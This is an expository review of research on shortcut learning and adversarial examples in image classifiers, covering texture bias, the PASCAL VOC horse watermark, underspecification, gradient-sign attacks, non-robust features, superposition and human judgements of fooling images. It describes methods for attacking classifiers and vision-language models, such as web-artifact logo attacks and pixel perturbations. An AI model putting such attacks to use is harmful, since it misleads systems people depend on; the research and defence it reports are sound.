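Geirhos and colleagues suspected that classifiers rely on texture because of the pictures they are trained on. Two of the researchers had already built networks that could use only small patches of an image, not the arrangement of the patches. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, such a network had the right ImageNet label among its top five guesses for 70.0% of pictures. If small patches are enough for that accuracy, a classifier has little need to learn shapes to do well on ImageNet. Geirhos and colleagues call texture a possible "shortcut", a cue that predicts the right label in the training data but isn't what the label means.

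To test the idea, they repainted every picture in ImageNet in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that surface texture no longer predicted the label but shape still did. The small-patch network scored only 10.0% on these pictures. They also tested a ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures, using the images whose shape and texture conflicted. Of its answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 81% named the shape, compared with 22% for the ordinary ResNet-50. Both networks had the same design, so the difference came from the training pictures.

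Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, also traced the preference for texture mainly to training. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, summarize that paper as finding that the training objective and alterations to the training pictures, such as blurring, mattered more than the network's design.

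### Does the texture claim hold up?

Burgert and colleagues chose their title to contradict the earlier one. They have three complaints about the conflicting pictures:

- The textures weren't pure. The texture of a chair, for example, can bring pieces of chairs with it.
- The texture covered the background as well as the object, so there was more of it for a classifier to find.
- People answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have steered them towards shape.

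They weakened one cue at a time, instead of setting two against each other, and measured the remaining accuracy. They used 800 ordinary photographs from the same 16 categories. To disrupt the overall shape, they cut each picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6-by-6 grid also broke up local shapes, such as an ear or a wheel. A smoothing filter reduced the texture, and converting the pictures to grey removed the colour. Twenty people did the same task, with a list of category names in place of the icons. The table gives accuracy as a share of what each achieved on unaltered pictures.

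| Who answered | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The 27.6% is hard to explain if the classifier mostly matches textures. Each piece in the 6-by-6 grid was about 37 pixels wide and kept all its texture, but the basic ResNet-50 still lost nearly three quarters of its accuracy. Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relied mainly on local shape.

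The comparison with the 79.5% is not entirely fair, because by the researchers' measures, a filter with nearly the same settings left about 52% of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left only about 18% of the shape. A stronger filter might have hurt the classifier's performance more. The researchers acknowledge that their methods reduce a cue without eliminating it, and that the cuts between the shuffled pieces could themselves cause errors.

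Geirhos and colleagues had claimed that texture mattered more than *global* shape. The new figures for those two are close, with 79.5% of accuracy left after smoothing and 83.2% after disrupting the overall shape. The large loss is for features such as ears and wheels, which lie somewhere between a texture and an outline, so part of the disagreement is about whether to count them as texture or shape. The two experiments also measure different things, since a classifier might do quite well without texture and still follow it when it conflicts with shape.

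In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 88 people identify the shape in some of the original conflicting pictures and the texture in others. Agreement was 0.73 for the shapes and 0.29 for the textures, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. People may therefore have answered "cat" partly because they couldn't tell what the texture was.

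The label set also makes a large difference. When Kim and colleagues let ImageNet classifiers choose from all their labels, the classifiers named the right shape for 4% of the conflicting pictures and the right texture for 21%. With a restricted label set, the figures were 20% and 30%. The shape's share of the matching answers thus rose from 16% to 40% with the same pictures and classifiers. This share also doesn't measure how much a classifier recognizes. A classifier that names the shape in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2% gets the same score as one that names them in 80% and 20%.

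Kim and colleagues built a replacement with 6,000 pictures, each carrying one cue that people can recognize easily. ResNet-50 favored neither cue on these, scoring 49% for texture compared with 77% on the older pictures. They validated their test partly by checking whether it gave the results they expected from different kinds of training, which is a weak check when those expectations are part of the dispute. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2025) also avoids the conflict between cues, and measures sensitivity to overall shape in pictures with little texture.

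The claim that ImageNet classifiers recognize everyday objects mainly by their texture now looks doubtful, at least in its general form. When Burgert and colleagues repeated their test on other kinds of images, classifiers for aerial photographs depended more on texture and classifiers for medical images more on colour. Texture is a reasonable cue for recognizing farmland from above, because farmland has no typical outline.

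### The horse and the copyright tag

The fault is much easier to identify in a classifier that recognizes horses by a photographer's copyright tag. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, studied one trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a widely used collection of 9,963 photographs. A recognizer has to decide whether each picture contains an example of each of 20 categories, so the correct answer for horses depends only on whether there is a horse in the picture.

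They compared a Fisher vector classifier with a neural network trained first on ImageNet and then on PASCAL VOC. The Fisher vector classifier, an older design, summarizes the local patterns in several regions of a picture as a long list of numbers, then computes a weighted sum of them. On horses, the classifier scored 80.45% and the network 81.60% in average precision, which measures how well a recognizer ranks pictures with a horse above pictures without one. These scores gave no sign that the two worked differently.

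The researchers found the difference with heatmaps, which mark how much each part of a picture contributed to the answer. They start from the score for "horse" and work backwards through the calculation, dividing the score among the inputs at each step:

Rᵢ = sum over j of (zᵢⱼ / total of all contributions to j) × Rⱼ

Here Rⱼ is unit j's share of the score, and zᵢⱼ is input i's contribution to that unit. If a unit's share is 10 and its two inputs contributed 6 and 2, those inputs get 7.5 and 2.5. At the end every pixel has a share, and the shares add up to the original score.

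For one picture, the network's heatmap highlighted the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's heatmap highlighted a small tag in the lower left corner naming the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explains that the pictures came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, where horse photographs very often carried a copyright watermark. Neither the organizers of the PASCAL VOC competition nor the participants noticed this for years.

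A heatmap is only an estimate of what mattered, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also edited the pictures.

| Picture | Fisher vector classifier's answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Horse with the tag | horse | correct |
| The same horse without the tag | no horse | wrong |
| Sports car on a meadow, without the tag | no horse | correct |
| The same car with the tag | horse | wrong |

The neural network's answer hardly changed when they removed the tag from a horse picture.

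The classifier was the same in all four rows. On pictures from PASCAL VOC, the tag helped it answer correctly. A photo that someone takes of their own horse has no tag, so the classifier makes an ordinary error. Anyone who learns about the tag can use the same rule to attack the classifier by pasting the tag onto a picture of a car.

The researchers' title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic around 1900 but was watching people's reactions for the answer. They write that, within this dataset, it is "completely valid" to connect horses with the tag. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020), which found the same shortcut in another kind of recognizer, adds that the model "has no way of knowing" that the cue would be unwanted later. Both remarks help explain the mistake, but "horse" still isn't a fair answer for a sports car, because the question was clear and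 the image contained no horse.

When Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the heatmaps of the horse pictures by similarity, they found that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the hurdles at riding competitions as well as the copyright tag. It recognized boats largely by the water, and it labeled a shipwreck on land "aeroplane". The researchers had made the neural network's input pictures square by repeating the outermost pixels to fill in the borders. In aeroplane pictures this mostly produced plain blue strips, which the network partly used to recognize aeroplanes.

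### Equal scores, different rules

The two horse recognizers illustrate underspecified training, in which several rules fit the training data equally well. A rule based on the animal and a rule based partly on the tag scored nearly the same. The recognizers are an imperfect example because they differed in design and one had already been trained on ImageNet. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) reports that VGG16, a neural network, also relied on the watermark in a horse picture after training on PASCAL VOC, so the network design alone did not prevent this.

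D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, removed these differences. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training, such as the network's starting values. The copies had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test pictures, with an average of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points.

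The researchers then tested the copies on coarsely pixelated versions of the test pictures. Average accuracy fell to 19.7%, and the standard deviation across copies rose to 2.4 points, more than twenty times what it had been. The small differences in accuracy on ordinary pictures hardly predicted which copies would do better on the pixelated ones.

The copies must have learned somewhat different rules, but the ordinary test didn't reveal the differences. Underspecified training explains why some copies did worse than others on pixelated pictures. Most of the drop needs a further explanation, since all 50 copies did badly.

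A similar pattern appears in a system that looks for signs of diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Ten versions of the system differed only in some random starting values, but their accuracy varied more on pictures from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test pictures. A clinic that uses such a camera could get a better or worse version by luck, and the standard test wouldn't show the difference.

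D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from cases where the data favor the shortcut. They cite a skin lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks may reflect things the doctors knew about the patient that the photograph doesn't show. A classifier that ignores the ink then scores worse on the test pictures, so no random seed would produce a classifier that ignores the ink and also gets the best score.

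Underspecified training is easy to confuse with an underspecified question. "Which of these 16 things is it?" is an underspecified question about a cat with elephant skin, even for a recognizer that had learned everything perfectly. "Is there a horse in this picture?" has a single right answer for the sports car, but the training was underspecified because its pictures did not determine how to find that answer.

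The remedies differ too. Some vision-language models changed their answer from the elephant to the cat when the question was clearer. A clearer question can't help the horse detector, because its question is always the same and already clear. That detector needs different training pictures, with untagged horses and tagged cars. The original ResNet-50 had both problems, because its task didn't specify shape or texture, and either would have worked on ImageNet's pictures. The repainted pictures resolved this by making texture useless.

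### Searching for accidental cues

Lapuschkin and colleagues found the horse tag by inspecting heatmaps, and they wanted to expose the problem. *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models* turns the same kind of accident into a method of attack. Vision-language models learn from enormous collections of web pictures that nobody has checked closely, and many of those pictures contain brand names and logos. A model can come to associate a logo with a kind of person or thing that the logo doesn't depict, much as the horse classifier associated a tag with horses.

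The attacker searches existing pictures for text and logos that mislead a model. The attacker doesn't need to know in advance which associations the model has picked up, or to compute a special pattern as the makers of the toaster sticker did. In *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models*, this method worked on five datasets and several kinds of model, including ones that answer in words. Text and graphics together worked better than either alone.

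Captions that mention the added graphic reduced the success rate by at most 15%. Someone could have gone through the 9,963 photographs in PASCAL VOC and removed the tags. That isn't feasible for a large part of the web, especially since the misleading graphics have nothing obvious in common.

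## Pixel changes too small to see

The standard adversarial example has no visible cue like the copyright tag that decided the classifier's answer in the horse photographs. Someone changes the pixels of a cat photograph so slightly that it looks the same, and the classifier answers "dog". As with the pixel changes that Fort computed, no better caption would excuse the answer, so this looks like the clearest case of an error that somebody caused. Yet some researchers have argued that even here the classifier responds to something that is really in the picture and is associated with dogs.

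### How tiny changes add up

An attacker who has a copy of the classifier can compute its gradient. This is a list that gives, for each pixel, how much the classifier's loss would rise or fall if that pixel became slightly brighter. The loss is the number that training tries to make small, and it is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, use only the sign of each entry:

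change to a pixel = ε × sign(gradient of the loss at that pixel)

Every pixel moves by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction raises the loss.

Suppose a classifier labels grey pictures of 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white). It multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight of either +0.02 or −0.02, adds up the products, and answers "cat" if the total is positive and "dog" if it is negative. A certain cat photograph has a total of +1. An attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by 0.01. Each change lowers the total by only 0.0002, but 10,000 of them lower it by 2, to −1, and the answer becomes "dog". In a file with 256 levels of brightness, each pixel has moved by two or three levels. Changes of the same size in random directions would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the total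 by about 0.02.

The effect grows with the number of pixels, while the change to any single pixel stays the same. Goodfellow and his co-authors argue that neural networks behave enough like this linear classifier to have the same weakness. They changed the answer of GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, by moving each pixel by about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also tested a remedy, adversarial training, which adds altered pictures with their correct labels to the training data. On handwritten digits, it lowered one network's error rate on altered pictures from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86% or more, as expected if random changes mostly cancel out.

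Goodfellow and colleagues considered the altered answers faults. An image file discards differences in pixel value smaller than its smallest step, so they thought it irrational for a classifier to respond to changes below that size. They compared such classifiers, which seem convincing on ordinary pictures but fail on others, to a Potemkin village.

### Cues that predict the label but break easily

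In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) start from the premise that training rewards only accuracy. A classifier will therefore use any pattern that predicts the label, with no preference for a tail or ears over a pattern that people can't see.

Their definitions cover a task with two classes, whose labels y are +1 and −1. A feature is any rule f that turns a picture x into a number, scaled so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

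average of y × f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ above 0

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after the most damaging change δ that the attacker may make:

average of the lowest possible y × f(x + δ) ≥ γ, for some γ above 0

A useful but non-robust feature agrees with the label on average, but no longer does after an attacker makes a permitted change to the image. For example, if a feature's average agreement with the label is 0.3 and a permitted change can always push it 0.5 the wrong way, an attack lowers the average to −0.2, and the feature then points to the wrong class. A feature with an average of 0.8 that an attacker can move by only 0.1 would still be at 0.7 and point to the right class.

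To find out whether real photographs contain such features, the researchers trained a classifier on pictures whose labels looked wrong:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on normal pictures with correct labels.
2. For every training picture, they picked a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule that sent each class to another one.
3. They changed the picture very slightly, so that the classifier gave the target class as its answer.
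4. They labelled the changed picture with the target class. A person would see a collection of clear photographs with wrong labels.
5. They trained a new classifier on this collection alone, then tested it on normal pictures with correct labels.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Normal pictures, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
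| Altered pictures, target class set by a rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would get 10% right on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most surprising. Suppose the rule labels every bird "cat" and every cat "deer". A new classifier that learned from the visible animals would label a normal cat "deer", which would be wrong. To answer "cat", it must have learned the faint pattern that the attack added to the birds, and that pattern must also occur in normal photographs of cats.

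The same idea would explain why a change computed for one classifier often fools another. Classifiers that learn from similar pictures are likely to pick up similar patterns. In support of this, Ilyas and colleagues found that the network designs that learned best from the mislabelled pictures were also the ones the original attack fooled most often.

They conclude that adversarial examples are a "fundamentally *human* phenomenon". The classifier uses cues that work, and people object because they expected it to use others. On this view, the altered cat resembles the cat with elephant skin, in which two cues that usually agree point to different animals.

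That comparison holds only in part. The origin of the picture with elephant skin doesn't settle what it shows, but the cat in an ordinary photograph stood in front of a camera, and editing the pixels later doesn't change which animal it was. Human preferences may determine which cues a classifier should use, but the animal's species doesn't depend on them. The faint pattern seems more like the copyright tag, which was good evidence of a horse until someone pasted it onto a picture of a car.

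Like the tag, it can cause errors without an attacker. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test pictures on which ordinary classifiers do worse than classifiers trained to resist small changes, and traces the errors to non-robust features. If that is right, the intent test would separate two errors that have the same cause inside the classifier.

### Some adversarial examples are just bugs

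In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published a discussion of the paper, including two commentaries that bear on how much the mislabelling experiment proves. An attack that pushes a picture towards "cat" may also slightly strengthen visible catlike cues, and when the labels are otherwise random, a new classifier can learn from those cues. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, calculated that they account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the new classifier's 88% accuracy. In the original team's reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) point out that the version with a fixed rule avoids this problem because its visible cues all favour the wrong label.

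Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a model on unaltered pictures that were all mislabelled, and it still did well enough on correctly labelled ones to show that it had learned something useful. The reply from Engstrom and colleagues suggests how this can happen. A mediocre classifier might call a horse on grass a "frog" because it connects green backgrounds with frogs. A new model that learns from this mistake will make the same connection, and will then get many real frogs right. They take this as support for their own view, since the new model learns the old one's cues. However, learning from seemingly absurd labels doesn't prove that the cues are invisible, since people can see green grass too.

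A more direct challenge came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He suspected that the usual way of computing an attack mixes two things, a step towards real properties of the target class and a step that exploits some quirk of one particular classifier. To turn a dog into a plane, for example, an attack might make the picture slightly bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky. He tried to keep only the quirk. Besides the classifier under attack, he trained ten others on the same pictures, and then searched for a small change that minimized

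loss of the attacked classifier for the target class + average loss of the other ten for the correct class

The change therefore had to fool one classifier while the other ten went on answering correctly. Nakkiran then trained fresh classifiers that had played no part in the search, and repeated the mislabelling experiment with a fixed rule. These are his results for CIFAR-10, with a limit on how far any single pixel could move:

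| | Usual attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the attacked classifier | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Also fools a fresh classifier | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| After training on the altered pictures: gives the correct label for normal pictures | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| After training on the altered pictures: gives the label that the rule assigns to the visible object | 40.4% | 75.9% |

Nakkiran's attack was almost as effective as the usual one, but hardly any of its changes fooled another classifier, and a new classifier learned almost nothing useful from them. A pattern that made one classifier answer "plane" gave other classifiers almost no evidence of a plane. Even with the usual attack, the new classifier's answers matched the visible object more often than the faint pattern, though this depends on the settings. When Nakkiran limited the total change instead, the answers matched the faint pattern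 33.2% of the time and the visible object 27.3%.

Nakkiran also built a task that, in his view, had no useful non-robust features. The pictures were entirely black or entirely white, apart from slight pixel noise, and one label in ten was wrong. On a brightness scale from −1 to 1, a sensible classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But changes of 0.01 could make a network trained until it memorized the wrong labels misclassify almost every test picture. When he stopped the training early, the network was robust.

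Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had not meant that all adversarial examples come from useful features, only that repairing such bugs won't remove the ones that do. That seems right, and it means that two altered pictures of cats can look the same to a person and both be classified as "dog" for different reasons. One carries a pattern that predicts dogs in ordinary photographs, while the other exploits an accident of one network's training. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) focuses on this distinction and argues that the theory of non-robust features leaves out the "adversarial bugs". The argument that the classifier has found real evidence therefore applies only to some of the pictures, and nobody can tell which by looking at them.

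### How real are the invisible cues?

If a cue is a real property of dogs, it should be useful to more than one kind of learner. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested this with four ways of training a network. The usual way uses labels. In the other three, the network learns without labels by matching different versions of a picture, filling in its hidden parts, or removing noise from it. Li and colleagues made one set of pictures that carried only a classifier's robust features and another that carried only its non-robust ones. They trained networks on each set, then checked how well a simple classifier could name the objects from what each network had learned.

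On CIFAR-10, the robust features gave at least 79.1% of the accuracy that normal pictures gave with every training method tested. For the non-robust features, the lowest of the four results was 30.7%, and the methods that learn without labels made little use of them. Attacks followed the same pattern, carrying over well between different network designs if both had learned from labels, but poorly between training methods, even when the design was the same.

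Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of training. Their results make it harder to believe that the classifier has detected something doglike in the altered cat. But they partly assume their conclusion by counting a feature as truly useful only if every training method can use it. A pattern could predict the label very well and still not help fill in the missing corner of a photograph. The mislabelling experiment is therefore still evidence that the patterns predict labels, though it is much less certain whether they amount to more than that. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the method to five collections of medical images.

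Another result in the 2019 paper has held up less well. Ilyas and colleagues also made a training set of mainly robust features, and reported that ordinary training on it produced a classifier with good resistance to attack. Li and colleagues repeated this with a stronger set of attacks and found little of that resistance, so filtering the training images this way is apparently not enough to protect a classifier.

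### Overlapping features and crowded image space

Newer explanations focus on how a network stores what it has learned. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) attributes adversarial examples to overlap between features. A network that represents more features than it has dimensions must let them overlap, so activating one slightly activates others, which researchers call superposition. In normal pictures, only a few features are active at a time and the overlaps do little harm, but an attacker can activate many at once. If "dog" overlaps by 0.05 with each of 200 unrelated features, raising every one of those by 0.1 raises "dog" by 0.1 × 0.05 × 200 = 1 (invented numbers again). Small changes add up across features inside the network just as they did across the 10,000 pixels.

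In *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on toy networks that represent 100 features with only 20 numbers. Networks whose features overlapped more were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced the overlap. For ResNet18, a real image classifier, they had to measure overlap indirectly and could show only that robust versions seem to have less of it. They conclude that overlap is sufficient to make a network vulnerable, but not necessary.

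On this account, the answer "dog" is harder to defend, because the altered cat would contain faint traces of many things unrelated to dogs, and the network would mix them up. The two explanations may still be compatible. According to *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026), adversarial training makes a network give up its non-robust features, so it has fewer features to store and they overlap less. The features it gave up had interfered with others more than the ones it kept had.

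In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) ask how many pictures a network would confidently call a cat. They start from random noise, adjust it until the network is more than 90% confident, repeat this many times, and estimate how many independent directions the resulting pictures vary in. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers, and the pictures an ordinary network assigns to a given class vary in about 3,060 directions, whereas natural photographs of one class vary in roughly 10 to 20. If the region that counts as "cat" fills nearly the whole space of possible pictures, every photograph of a dog must lie close to it. In tests on 18 networks, those with smaller regions were harder to attack.

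CLIP had the same problem. The researchers also gave it a caption of random letters, and the pictures that matched that caption varied in about as many directions as those that matched "a photo of a bedroom".

The comparison with people is slightly uneven, because Salvatore and colleagues compare everything the network accepts with only existing photographs. People would also recognize a cat in a drawing or under a lot of speckle, so the human figure is probably too low. Even so, many of the pictures that the network classifies as cats with high confidence look like plain noise, and it is hard to think of a question about such a picture to which "cat" would be a fair answer.

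### When an error is excusable

Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, chose a task in which they could measure exactly how close an image is to the boundary between two classes, which nobody can do for natural photographs. A program draws a curvy line, and the classifier has to classify it by whether it crosses itself. The program draws each line from a list of numbers that fixes its shape, so it can compute the correct answer for every drawing. It can also make any number of drawings, and the researchers trained on 66 million of them.

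The researchers measured the difficulty of a drawing by how far they had to change its shape before the true answer changed. A drawing in which two parts of the line nearly touch needs only a small change, while one with a big open loop needs a large one. The classifier correctly identified 98.75% of normal test drawings. Of the drawings it got wrong, 53% had a true answer that changed within the smallest distance tested, compared with 6% of all drawings. These errors are understandable because people also find the drawings hard.

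The errors from tiny pixel changes, by contrast, turned up at all distances from the true boundary, in about the same proportions as the drawings, and many involved an obvious loop. Kindermans and Staats then tried two ways of keeping the attacked pictures within the range of the classifier's training data. They let the attacker change only the shape of the line, so that every result was a drawing the program could have made. Separately, they added random noise to the training drawings, so that the classifier had already been trained on slightly altered pixels.

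| Attack | Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Normal | 98.75% |
| Tiny pixel changes | Normal | 12.86% |
| Changes to the shape of the line | Normal | 94.8% |
| Tiny pixel changes | With added noise | 92.84% |

Either way, the number of errors under attack fell by more than 90%, and the remaining errors tended to lie closer to the true boundary. The figures for shapes and pixels aren't strictly comparable, since the two kinds of change can't be measured on the same scale, but the researchers used the most effective size of shape change they found.

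An error can reasonably be called excusable if the picture is nearly a case of the other class, so that a careful person might also get it wrong. Most of the pixel errors fall far short of that standard. Another possible excuse is that the classifier was not trained on pictures of that kind. Meng and Chen include the same condition in their definition, which requires that an adversarial picture not occur naturally for the task. A developer might accept this excuse, but a user who can see the loop has little reason to.

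The task is also much tidier than recognizing photographs. When Kindermans and Staats doubled the width and height of the drawings and the size of the attack, accuracy with added noise was 88.52%. They note that the same defence had worked far less well on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and they expect adversarial examples to remain even with a larger and cleaner ImageNet. With real photographs, we usually can't tell whether a faint change has produced a picture that no camera would take. They also acknowledge that their results don't rule out useful non-robust features, because some clear errors remained.

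### When the answer should have changed

A classifier can also fail by ignoring a change. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) built an ImageNet classifier they could run backwards. For each picture, the network produces 1,000 class scores and many other numbers that don't affect its answer. They combined the class scores from one picture with the other numbers from a second one, then ran the network in reverse. The result looked like the second picture, but the network gave it exactly the same 1,000 probabilities as the first. A similar attack worked on an ordinary ResNet.

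These changes were large. Jacobsen and colleagues point out that if the size of a change isn't limited, the same picture can be an example of both kinds of failure. Suppose a changed picture looks like a dog and the classifier says "cat". The change wrongly altered the answer if the original picture showed a dog, and wrongly left the answer alone if the original showed a cat.

The same failure also occurs within the limits that researchers use for small changes. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives the extreme example of a classifier that answers "cat" to every picture. No small change can fool it, but it is useless. Real defences have the same problem to a lesser degree. One of them turns every pixel of a handwritten digit pure black or pure white before classifying it. This removes most small changes,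 but it can also turn a 1 and a 4 that look quite different to a person into the same image.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for such cases systematically in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. Their program took a handwritten digit, searched for the most similar picture of a different digit, allowing for slight shifts and rotations, and altered the original to look more like it, within a fixed limit. In one case, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5. They also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then said what they saw, and a change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit. When each pixel could change by at most 0.4, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), 37% of the program's changes succeeded, compared with 88% of those made by hand.

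One classifier had been mathematically proved to keep its correct answer on at least 87% of the test digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 digits altered by the program, it gave the original label 96% of the time, but its answer matched what people now saw only 63% of the time. On the digits altered by hand, it matched only 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it only guaranteed that the answer would stay the same, and many of these altered digits should have received a different answer.

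Defences made this failure more common. When the program had changed which digit people saw in an image, a classifier with no defence gave the new label 51% of the time, and one designed to resist such changes gave it 8% of the time. The more strongly Tramèr and colleagues trained a classifier against small changes, the more often it missed the new digit.

A change of 0.4 per pixel is easy to see, so these cases don't contradict the original idea of an imperceptible change. But the numerical limit in the small-change test can be too low, which leaves out harmless changes that a classifier should withstand. It can also be too high, so that a classifier scores better by keeping an answer that has become false, such as "1" after a pen stroke has made the digit a 7.

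No single limit on pixel changes suits every picture. Tramèr and colleagues show two altered versions of a goldfinch photograph, one with faint random noise all over it and one with a pineapple where the bird was. Both are equally far from the original by the usual formula.

A better formula would have to place every picture closer to all pictures of its own class than to any picture of another class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a formula is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because anyone who had one could label a new picture by copying the label of its nearest neighbour. The small-change test therefore can't replace a judgement about what the altered picture shows, except where the change is so slight that nobody would dispute what the picture shows.

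## What people see in images made to fool machines

The small-change test relies on a judgement about what the altered picture shows, and people are the obvious judges. The human-agreement test requires giving people the classifier's task, which is to pick the best match from a fixed list. This is an odd task for a person. When researchers have asked people to do it, some have given the same strange answers as the classifier.

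### Patterns that a network labels "baseball"

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, made pictures that look like abstract patterns or television static but that a network confidently labels as familiar objects. Researchers usually call these fooling images. They don't start from a photograph. A program breeds them by trial and error:

1. Keep the best picture found so far for each of ImageNet's thousand classes.
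2. Pick one of these pictures and change it at random.
3. Run the classifier on the result.
4. If the new picture scores higher for some class than that class's current best, let it take that place, and go back to the second step.

In one version, the program changed each pixel separately, which produced static. After 20,000 rounds the classifier's median confidence was only 21.59%, though for 45 classes the program found static that the classifier labelled with at least 99% confidence. In another version, the program changed a formula that computes each pixel's colour from its position, which produced symmetrical and repeating patterns. Median confidence for these patterns reached 88.11% after 5,000 rounds, about the same as for real photographs.

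Many of the patterns contain features of the class the recognizer assigns them. The "baseball" has red stitching on a white background, the "starfish" has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "remote control" has a grid of buttons. Nguyen and colleagues explain that a picture can be assigned to a class without showing the whole object, as long as it has the features that distinguish that class from the others. They thought that nobody would call the pattern a baseball unprompted, but that people who know the label can often see which features led to it.

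The classifier also had no "none of these" option. The researchers added a class for fooling images, trained a new network with it, and bred new patterns against that network. The median confidence fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the remedy failed with handwritten digits. After 15 rounds of retraining, the program still found meaningless patterns that the network labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence, so the missing option cannot be the whole explanation.

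### Guessing the machine's answer

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) gave 1,800 people recruited online a version of the classifier's task. They told most participants about a machine that names what is in a picture and sometimes "gives surprising answers", and asked them to guess its answer.

In the simplest design, people saw a fooling image with two labels, the machine's label for that image and its label for another image chosen at random from the same set of 48. In a harder design, they chose among all 48 labels. Other groups saw altered digits, static, photographs with a small patch of altered pixels in one corner, or computer models of objects with altered surfaces, such as an orange that a classifier labels a power drill. Those who saw the digits had to choose a digit other than the obvious one.

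In most of the experiments, between 81% and 90% of participants agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict. One group chose among the 48 labels without being told about a machine, and matched the machine's answers about as well as the group asked to guess them.

Zhou and Firestone don't think people really recognized baseballs in these patterns. They distinguish looking *like* something from looking *to be* that thing. A cloud can look like a dog, but nobody thinks it is one. Neither the classifier, which has to return a label, nor the participants could express that difference. Shah makes a similar defence of CLIP, which had no caption for an apple with a note on it.

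### How much agreement was there?

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the same data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* and found much weaker agreement between people and the machine. The table compares the share of participants who did better than chance with the average share of images on which participants matched the machine.

| Pictures | Options | Participants who beat guessing | Average match with the machine | Expected from guessing |
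|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling patterns | 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Static | 8 pictures | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits | 9 digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with an altered patch | 2 labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Altered 3D objects | 2 labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The 88% in the first row depends on a generous definition of agreement. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone who matched the machine at least twice as agreeing with it, plus half of those who matched it exactly once. Someone who picks among 48 labels at random, 48 times, will match the machine once on average. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that about 45% of participants guessing at random would count as agreeing. None of the 335 people who chose among 48 labels matched the machine on even half of the pictures.

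The critics accept that the original count is a reasonable way to test whether people do better than guessing, and people clearly do. A match rate of 10% is almost five times what guessing would give, but it also means that people's answers differed from the machine's 90% of the time.

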